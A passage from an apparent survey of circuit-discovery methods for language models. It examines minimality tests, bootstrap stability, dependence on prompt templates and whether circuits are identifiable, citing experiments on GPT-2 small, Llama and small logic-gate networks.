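4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The test used 10,000 random edges for each of the two GPT-2 small circuits and 1,000 for each of the others.
5. Call the original edge unnecessary if it clearly fails to have a larger effect than 90% of the random edges.

Suppose removing an edge changes the logit difference by 0.03. The edge counts as unnecessary if only 600 of 1,000 random edges have a smaller effect when removed, but it stays in the circuit if 950 do. A circuit fails the test if it has even one unnecessary edge after correcting for the number of edges tested.

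Shi and colleagues added two other tests. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher on the task than the full model, which should happen on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%, with a margin for chance. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. If they are, the rest of the network still has information relevant to the task.

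The tests covered six published circuits. Two were the known circuits of compiled transformers. The others include the induction circuit, which continues repeated text in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation in a four-layer model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
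| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear. The paper's main text lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing the test and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the random ones.

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt never outscores the model, so it fails just as a useless circuit would. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3% to 10%.

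The minimality test removes only one edge at a time, so two edges that can replace each other both look unnecessary, even if the circuit needs one of them. Shi and colleagues therefore also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. Cumulative removal gives stronger evidence of unnecessary edges than single removals do. This finding is consistent with the result that all 26 IOI heads have some effect, because a head can have an effect even if some of its edges are unnecessary.

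The random edges are also an imperfect standard. If the circuit is incomplete, a random path may include a useful edge that the circuit lacks, which makes the standard too strict. If the random edges have almost no effect, as in the docstring model, even a trivial edge can exceed the standard. A circuit also passes unless the data show a problem, so a test with few prompts can miss a real one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

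The published circuits are still far from arbitrary. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

Lower bounds from breaking sets also need care in language models because removing more units can do less damage. Shi and colleagues found that ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit with counterfactual activations did more damage than ablating the whole model. They did not see this with zero ablation. Under a monotone test, removing more units could never turn a failure into a pass.

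### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

After the study on capital cities, Yavuz ran a second one that tested every subset of a small group of neurons. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba to reach the answer, "Scar".

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and patched them, replacing their activations with those produced by the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then measured the effect of patching each of the 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons.

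| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions where patching all 12 flips the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Smallest subset on other questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

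The full group of 12 is therefore larger than necessary to change the answer, and often no single part of it is essential. For the Lion King question, changing the answer in Llama and Gemma takes at least seven of the 12, so any two subsets that do so must overlap.

The subsets that flip an answer when patched are breaking sets, since the rest of the model stays intact. Two separate breaking sets suggest that this patch must leave out at least one neuron from each set to keep the answer from flipping. They do not show that the model has two separate circuits for "Scar".

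Separate subsets may also reflect how close the answer was to flipping. The neurons' effects roughly add up. In a typical question, a scaled sum of their individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1. If that preference starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into three separate groups that each flip it. If it starts at 7.5, flipping takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight overlap.

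The results fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

The study also shows that two kinds of minimality are easy to confuse. Yavuz first checked whether a subset was minimal by removing one neuron at a time, which would have accepted subsets that were only locally minimal. Yavuz then corrected the check to cover all smaller subsets.

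Even the corrected results are minimal only within the 12 selected neurons. Yavuz chose these neurons mainly by their individual effects, so the selection may have missed neurons that matter only in combination. The patches affected only the last token. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from logits, without checking the text the model would generate.

### A procedure for large models

In a large model, an experimenter can test removing components one at a time and in some small groups, but proving that a circuit is the smallest possible would take too much computation. The following procedure combines the methods above.

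1. **Fix the test.** Choose the prompts, the ablation, the measure and the pass threshold before searching. Decide whether the circuit should include backups. If it should, look for a complete circuit instead, because the steps below will delete them.
2. **Find a starting circuit.** Rank the edges with an attribution method and use binary search to find a short list of top edges that passes. This takes about 15 tests for GPT-2 small.
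3. **Remove single edges.** Go through the circuit from the lowest-ranked edge upwards, deleting each edge if the circuit still passes without it. Repeat until a full pass deletes nothing. One pass through a circuit of 300 edges takes at most 300 tests.
4. **Change the order.** Repeat step 3 from the same starting circuit with several random orders, and keep the smallest result. If the results differ in size, the larger ones may be subset-minimal, but they are not the smallest.
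5. **Remove small groups.** Try all pairs if possible, which takes 4,950 tests for a circuit of 100 edges. Otherwise, try groups that are likely to cancel out, such as a name mover head with a negative one. For a group of about 12 units, test every subset.
6. **Compare with random additions.** Inflate the circuit with random paths to see whether the remaining edges matter more than arbitrary ones.
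7. **Look for a lower bound.** Search the full model for breaking sets that do not overlap. Their number is a lower bound on the circuit's size only if the test is monotone, so also check whether adding units ever turns a pass into a failure. One such case is enough to invalidate the bound.
8. **Test on new prompts.** Repeated deletion can fit a circuit to the sample, since an edge that matters only for rare prompts may look useless. If the circuit fails on new prompts, go back to step 2 with a larger sample.

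A circuit that passes step 3 is locally minimal under the chosen test. Testing pairs rules out only unnecessary pairs, not larger groups, so the experimenter should report the largest group size tested rather than call the circuit subset-minimal. To call it the smallest circuit, the experimenter needs a valid lower bound on circuit size that equals the size of this circuit.

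## Testing whether the same circuit comes back

A reliable circuit must stay faithful on new prompts and must also be stable. Stability means that a second experimenter who runs the same method on new prompts should get much the same circuit. Researchers check this by repeating the discovery many times and comparing the resulting circuits.

### How to bootstrap a circuit

Collecting a hundred new datasets is rarely practical, so Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. The full test has six steps.

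1. Draw as many prompts as the original set contains, at random and with replacement, and keep each prompt with its counterfactual. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Rerun the whole pipeline on the new set, including edge selection and pruning.
3. Repeat until there are at least 100 circuits.
4. Calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 circuits.
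5. Measure the faithfulness of each circuit on prompts that played no part in the discovery, and report the spread as well as the mean.
6. Go back to the original prompts and change one setting at a time, such as the ablation or the rule for combining scores.

For attribution methods, the bootstrap needs almost no extra compute. An edge's score is an average over prompts, so the experimenter can store each prompt's scores once and average them again for every resample. ACDC has to repeat its search for each resample, and the mask methods have to train again.

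The distribution of the Jaccard indices is worth plotting because it can have several peaks, as Méloux and colleagues sometimes found in GPT-2 small. Several peaks can occur if the method switches between a few distinct circuits, or if a few borderline edges appear in some circuits but not others.

The Jaccard index falls faster than the share of common edges. Two circuits of 100 edges have an index of 0.80 if they share 89 edges and 0.33 if they share 50. Differences in size also lower the index. A circuit of 50 edges contained in one of 100 has an index of 0.50, so stability tests should compare circuits of equal size where possible.

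### How much overlap chance would produce

Two circuits can share edges even if a method picks them at random. Suppose each contains $k$ of the network's $n$ edges. Any edge of the first circuit then has a probability of $k/n$ of being in the second, so the two share $k^2/n$ edges on average. The expected Jaccard index is about

$$\frac{k^2/n}{2k-k^2/n}=\frac{k}{2n-k}.$$

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, uses this formula as a baseline for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges.

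| Edges in each circuit | Share of the network | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.003 |
| 500 | 1.5% | 0.008 |
| 3,249 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 16,246 | 50% | 0.33 |

Almost any overlap between small circuits is more than chance would produce, so exceeding chance is weak evidence that a method has found the same circuit again. When each circuit contains half of the edges, random selection alone gives a Jaccard index of about 0.33.

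The consistency index corrects for this. If two circuits of $k$ edges share $r$ of them, it equals

$$I=\frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)},$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 on average for random ones. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) applied both indices to bootstrap samples to check whether a medical model kept selecting the same predictors. Two circuits that share three quarters of their edges have a Jaccard index of 0.60 at any size. Their consistency index is 0.75 if they have 200 edges each, but only 0.50 if they contain half of the network.

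Random edges are a weak baseline because a method may favour the same units whatever the task. Li and Subramani measured an average overlap of 0.56 between the component circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. A stricter baseline is the overlap with circuits of the same size that the same method finds for an unrelated task.

### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux and colleagues traced the instability to the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt for IOI and Greater-Than. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

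The first figure reflects real differences between sentences, while EAP's also includes the noise that its gradients add.

Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is accurate enough to rank an edge with a score of 10 above one with a score of 5. However, a circuit of fixed size needs a cut-off, and many edges near it may have almost the same score. Small errors then determine which of them are included. This instability affects the edges near the cut-off much more than the strongest edges.

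### Results under resampling

Méloux and colleagues ran the bootstrap with EAP-IG on three tasks, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also repeated circuit discovery on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
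| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Published average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The published averages cover different rows, because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. On the five rows that have all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between the bootstrap and paraphrasing is even larger than in the published averages.

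The table does not establish Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that a model's general mechanism is more stable under rewording than its individual edges are under resampling. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar if nothing else changed. The circuits also differed in quality. For IOI in Llama, they disagreed with the full model's answer on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test, but on only 15% with new datasets. The tests probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the number of prompts.

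The perfect score in the table is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In a separate comparison of settings, EAP-IG's circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small had only one edge, and a method can easily find the same strongest edge every time.

### The proposed threshold of 0.8

As a tentative guideline, Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the one with the single-edge circuit meets this guideline.

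Researchers in feature selection have used a much lower threshold. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) cites Kuncheva's proposal to call a selection highly stable if a stability measure based on the consistency index is above 0.5. For small circuits of equal size, 0.5 on this measure corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.33, which nearly every combination in the table reaches. A Jaccard index of 0.8 corresponds to about 0.89 on Kuncheva's measure.

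A fixed threshold is also stricter for small circuits. If one edge in a seven-edge circuit is replaced, the index drops to 6/8, or 0.75. In a 100-edge circuit, 11 edges can be replaced before the index falls below 0.8.

Reporting how often each edge appears is more informative. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, calls an edge stable if it appears in more than 90% of runs, borderline between 50% and 90%, and unstable below that. Suppose every run returns the same 60 edges plus 40 that differ each time. The Jaccard index between any two runs is 60/140, or 0.43, so the circuit fails the threshold by a wide margin. But 60 of the 100 edges appear in every run, and an explanation based on those 60 would not depend on the sample.

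### Changing one setting at a time

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the method's settings. For Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, their reference circuit, found using EAP-IG with mean ablation, had 28 edges. The published sizes and Jaccard indices are enough to calculate how many edges each of the other circuits shares with the reference circuit.

| Settings | Edges | Shared with the reference | Jaccard index |
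|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual instead of mean activations | 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| The same, with EAP instead of EAP-IG | 23 | 15 | 0.417 |
| The same, with EAP-IG blending activations instead of inputs | 17 | 4 | 0.098 |
| The same, with each edge's median score instead of the sum | 10 | 3 | 0.086 |

All 16 edges left after the first change are in the reference circuit, so the change looks large but only makes the circuit smaller. The value of 0.086 reflects both two changes and a large difference in size, since a circuit of 10 edges could score at most 10/28, or 0.36. Even so, this circuit shares only three of its ten edges with the reference, so the choice between sum and median matters.

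All four circuits in the table disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts, and their KL divergence was the same to two digits. Different edges may do the same job, or circuits this small may hardly affect the output. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the same pattern appears in the experiment's IOI results for the same model, where five circuits with between 3 and 12 edges all disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits that barely work is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable.

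In GPT-2 small, 330 circuits for Greater-Than, found with different combinations of settings, drew on the same small set of edges. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and one edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits.

Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of seven choices for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for a circuit of median size, and the median index was 0.04. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The index between a 10-edge circuit and a 1,000-edge circuit cannot exceed 0.01.

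Mahale also briefly described each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The descriptions of two circuits differed 73% of the time. Holding the evaluation metric fixed reduced this to 59%, while fixing any other single choice left it at 70% or more. Fixing the sample of prompts made the least difference.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the description, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain some consistent information about location, but two reasonable analysts could still place the same behaviour in different parts of the model.

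### Reducing the noise

Using more prompts reduces instability that comes from sampling. *Seeing Through Circuits* searched for circuits 20 times per image class at each of five dataset sizes, from 8 to 128 images, and the overlap between the circuits rose with every increase in size. An experimenter can also plot overlap against the number of prompts for a language task. If the overlap levels off well below 1, collecting more prompts of the same kind is unlikely to remove the remaining instability.

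Better scores can also make circuits more consistent across samples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested its conductance-based method, CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved. The paper compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. It did this for three tasks and four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

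CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so it did not achieve this by returning the same edges regardless of the task. The test used only four samples, so it measures the variation less precisely than a bootstrap with 100.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a circuit's structure stays the same under a bounded number of changes to the dataset used to find it, rather than estimating how stable the structure is.

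### Different templates, different circuits

The same CEAP study found that circuits vary with the prompt template, and that better scoring does not remove this variation. It took 1,000 prompts for a task, written in several templates, and searched for a circuit on each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. On Greater-Than, the differences were gradual, without clear groups.

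Two prompts show how different the templates can be. "The senators like to watch television shows and" needs a plural verb, and its counterfactual changes "senators" to "senator". "The teachers the parent" needs a singular verb, and its counterfactual changes "parent" to "parents". In the first prompt, attention heads have to carry information from an early noun to the end, but in the second the noun is already the last word. We should therefore expect the circuits to differ somewhat.

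The circuits for these prompts were similar in size but had a Jaccard index of only 0.13. The paper tested each circuit on both prompts and measured the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

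The second circuit works fairly well on the first prompt, despite the small overlap between the two circuits. The first circuit gives a negative result on the second prompt, and the paper concludes that it pushes the model in the wrong direction. But a circuit that did nothing could produce the same result, because everything outside it runs on the counterfactual prompt, which calls for the other verb form.

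The paper then tested whether sparse models, in which training sets most weights to zero, use one circuit for all templates. The two programming tasks were closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark and continuing a line after "else" or "elif". The most comparable pair of models was an ordinary one and a sparse one with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. On the first task, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the second task, the average was 0.39 in both.

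Among the sparse models, circuits overlapped more in models with fewer nonzero weights. As the count fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the index rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But circuits for different tasks also became more alike. The models may have reused the same few units for everything, so the increased overlap is not good evidence that they merged their separate circuits into one.

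### Why paraphrasing can look harmless

The CEAP study found nearly separate circuits for different templates, while Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing. These results may not conflict, because the CEAP study compared circuits selected for individual prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared circuits selected for whole datasets, after averaging edge scores over each dataset.

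Suppose template A uses 50 edges, template B uses 50 others, and every dataset contains both templates in equal numbers. Averaging the scores will give the same 100 edges each time, so circuits from different datasets will have a Jaccard index of 1. A circuit from a single A prompt and one from a single B prompt will have an index of 0. Both values are correct, but only the single-prompt comparison shows that there are two mechanisms.

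The tasks also differed. The 0.799 covers only IOI and Greater-Than, while the sharpest split between templates occurred in subject–verb agreement.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that averaging can combine mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and ran EAP-IG on the mixture. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The table shows faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits with 5% of the edges.

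| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. A high faithfulness score on a varied dataset therefore does not show that the model uses a single mechanism, and neither does a high Jaccard index between circuits found on such datasets.

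### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

Rai and colleagues next tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. IOI, for example, had versions with two people and with three. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

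| Task | Pairs of variants where both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly describes that behaviour. The margin for failure also does not account for the choice of discovery prompts. A second circuit from the same variant might sometimes fall short too, so rerunning discovery on new prompts from that variant would be a useful control.

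Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all. All three values are far above the chance level of 0.03 for circuits of this size. A stability test should therefore also check transfer by running each circuit on the prompts that produced the others.

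### Explaining a single prompt

If circuits depend on the prompt, an alternative is to look for a separate circuit for each prompt. The first difficulty is measuring how faithful each circuit is. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found extreme faithfulness scores even when each prompt had its own circuit. On one prompt, the score of a 31-edge circuit was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while that of a larger circuit was about 80 away.

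The paper attributes most of these extremes to dividing by a small full-model effect, since the raw error on such prompts was usually smaller than on others.

These prompts score badly for a second reason. When the effect is weaker, the contributions of the most important edges shrink much more than those of the many minor ones. Suppose the circuit's edges contribute 8 to an effect of 10 on one prompt, and 0.5 to an effect of 2 on another. The circuit misses 20% of the first effect and 75% of the second, although the amount it misses falls from 2 to 1.5. Step 5 of the bootstrap should therefore report the raw error alongside the normalised score.

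Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran into the same problem with exam questions and limited the score to values between 0 and 1. In the notation used for faithfulness on MIB, their measure is

$$\mathrm{NDF}(C)=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{m(N)-m(C)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}\right|,\,1\right).$$

On one question, the model's result was −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the counterfactual, while the circuit's was 0.10. The usual formula gives a score of 2.15, and NDF gives 0. NDF stops one prompt from dominating an average, but it still divides by the small difference between the model's two results. An error of 0.14 therefore counts as complete failure here, but would score 0.86 on a question where that difference was 1.

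The second difficulty is noise, because there is nothing to average over with a single prompt. Wu and Barez had a language model paraphrase each question nine times, found a circuit for the original and each paraphrase, and kept the one that was most faithful on the original question. For questions from the exam benchmark MMLU in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 1.3% of the edges reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, EAP-IG needed about 52% of the edges to match that score.

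This procedure selects and scores the circuit on the same question, so more attempts can only raise the score, and some winning circuits may have scored well by luck. Wu and Barez checked this on one IOI sentence, using other IOI sentences in place of paraphrases. The circuits for that sentence and the circuit for the whole task had 500 edges each, and all of them shared 66 edges. Three random circuits of that size would usually have no edge in common, so the method was finding variants of a shared core. They also tested whether the score predicts how useful a circuit is for reducing gender bias. On 32 prompts that brought out this bias in GPT-2 small, removing gender-related features found in the most faithful circuit reduced it by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful one.

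### Narrow the task or give up the single circuit

One response to template dependence is to define tasks more narrowly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests treating a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Rai and colleagues use a similar idea. They list the edges that matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar lists and find one circuit per group.

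Their grouping worked best where the differences were clearest. It completely separated prompts from unrelated tasks and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those seven pairs, the new circuits also divided clearly by variant, compared with two pairs when the groups were random. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance. One-way transfer is a problem for any such grouping because the two variants neither share a circuit nor have fully separate ones.

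Defining tasks by their circuits can also make the claim circular. If a prompt belongs to the task only when the circuit works on it, the circuit can never fail on its own task. To avoid this, an experimenter has to state in advance which prompts belong, for example "sentences in which the changed noun comes last", and test that rule on new prompts.

The other response is to stop looking for one circuit per task. The CEAP paper argues that a comprehensive task circuit may be unattainable because no dataset covers every way to phrase a task. Wu and Barez's circuits for single prompts avoid this problem, but they yield no predictions about other prompts. Méloux and colleagues propose describing a distribution over possible circuits, with the bootstrap results as a first approximation. This shows the uncertainty, but a distribution from mixed prompts can still hide separate mechanisms.

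Narrowing the task is a more practical way to compare discovery methods. Researchers can run each method on one template at a time, bootstrapping within each template and testing whether the circuits transfer between templates. If two methods disagree within a template, the prompts' wording cannot be the reason. If they agree within templates but differ on the pooled data, it is probably because they combine prompts that use different circuits in different ways.

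## Testing whether the circuit is the only one

A method that returns the same circuit on every sample may still be overlooking others that would pass the same tests.

### Identifiability and reliability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. With $P_\theta$ for the distribution that the parameters $\theta$ produce, this means

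$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

Suppose a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels. A thousand readings will determine the sum precisely, but 2 kg and 3 kg will always fit them as well as 1 kg and 4 kg. Only a different kind of measurement, such as weighing one parcel alone, can distinguish the two possibilities.

An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to circuits in networks that compute logical functions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that identifiability depends on three choices: the questions about the network that an explanation has to answer, the explanations allowed as candidates, and the measure of error. In a circuit search, the only question is usually what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

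The table separates identifiability from reliability.

| Situation | Same circuit every time? | Only one circuit meets the criteria? | Circuit contains everything the model uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has two identical circuits, and the method always picks the one with lower-numbered heads | Yes | No | No |
| The model has two identical circuits, and the method picks one at random | No | No | No |
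| One circuit is slightly better than all others, but the sample is too small to show it | No | Yes | Possibly |
| The model can use either A alone or B and C together, and the method looks for the smallest circuit | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, the criterion singles out {A} but leaves out B and C, which the model also runs.

### Separating two copies by intervening on them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the simplest case of redundancy. A model receives an input of 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Ablation sets a unit to 0.

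The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's output perfectly. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but does not distinguish {A} from {B}, because swapping the two units leaves the model unchanged.

Interventions inside the circuit distinguish the candidates. The table shows the output for an input of 0. Setting a unit outside the circuit has no effect, because that unit is ablated.

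| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the model in every column. If at least one candidate matches the model on every test, further tests can only shorten the list of candidates that do. We knew which interventions would help in this example, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

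### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no errors.

Next, they looked for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. Many neurons allow more than one reading because their activations take more than two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.6 when neither input is true, 0.1 when one is true and −0.1 when both are. If every value above 0.3 counts as "true", the neuron is a NOR gate, which is true only when neither input is. If the cut-off is 0, it is a NAND gate, which is true unless both inputs are. A neuron in another of their XOR networks has exactly these two readings, with cut-offs of 0.32 and about 0.

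Méloux and colleagues also started from two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested each mapping by replacing a neuron's value with its value from another input, as MIB does to test causal variables. They scored the mapping by the share of replacements that produced the output the formula predicts, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each formula.

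When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the two trends give no clear prediction for them.

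The counts also overstate how much the explanations disagree, because a circuit that passes usually still passes with a useless edge added, and the larger version is counted as another circuit. XOR is also an easy test, since it requires only four yes-or-no answers. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. The large number of explanations therefore reflects how permissive the criteria are, and doesn't show that training builds redundant mechanisms.

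They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, any of which could complete a valid circuit for the earlier layers. However, these last layers were again only three neurons wide, so the result provides little evidence about how much redundancy large layers have.

### Two IOI circuits that share 96 edges

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small, where nobody can list all the circuits. They used DiscoGP, which sets removed edges to zero. After finding one circuit, they trained a new mask with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

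$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

$E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ contains the edges of the earlier circuit, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$. Accuracy is the share of IOI sentences for which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
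| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of its complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. With 32,491 edges in the graph, two random circuits of these sizes would share

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32491} \approx 46$$

edges on average, for a Jaccard index of 1.9%. The real overlap is about twice that. It is also more than seven standard deviations above the random average, so some edges are clearly more useful than others. Still, over 90% of each circuit is absent from the other.

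This is also the least similar pair. In a separate series of runs with the penalty, the first two circuits had an index of 12.9%. The circuits from two runs without the penalty, which differed only in their random starting points, had an index of 18.5%. DiscoGP therefore tends to choose certain edges when there is no penalty, but it can find a circuit without many of them.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on a Python documentation task and on several grammar tasks. In each case they found two circuits with at least 91% accuracy and an overlap of 5% to 11%.

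The IOI circuits look more alike at the level of whole units, where their overlap is 64%. However, each circuit includes about 70% of the units, so random selection would give an overlap of about 54%.

### How much depends on the criterion

Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times and found that only 20 edges appeared in every IOI circuit without the penalty, and only 11 with it. They concluded that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

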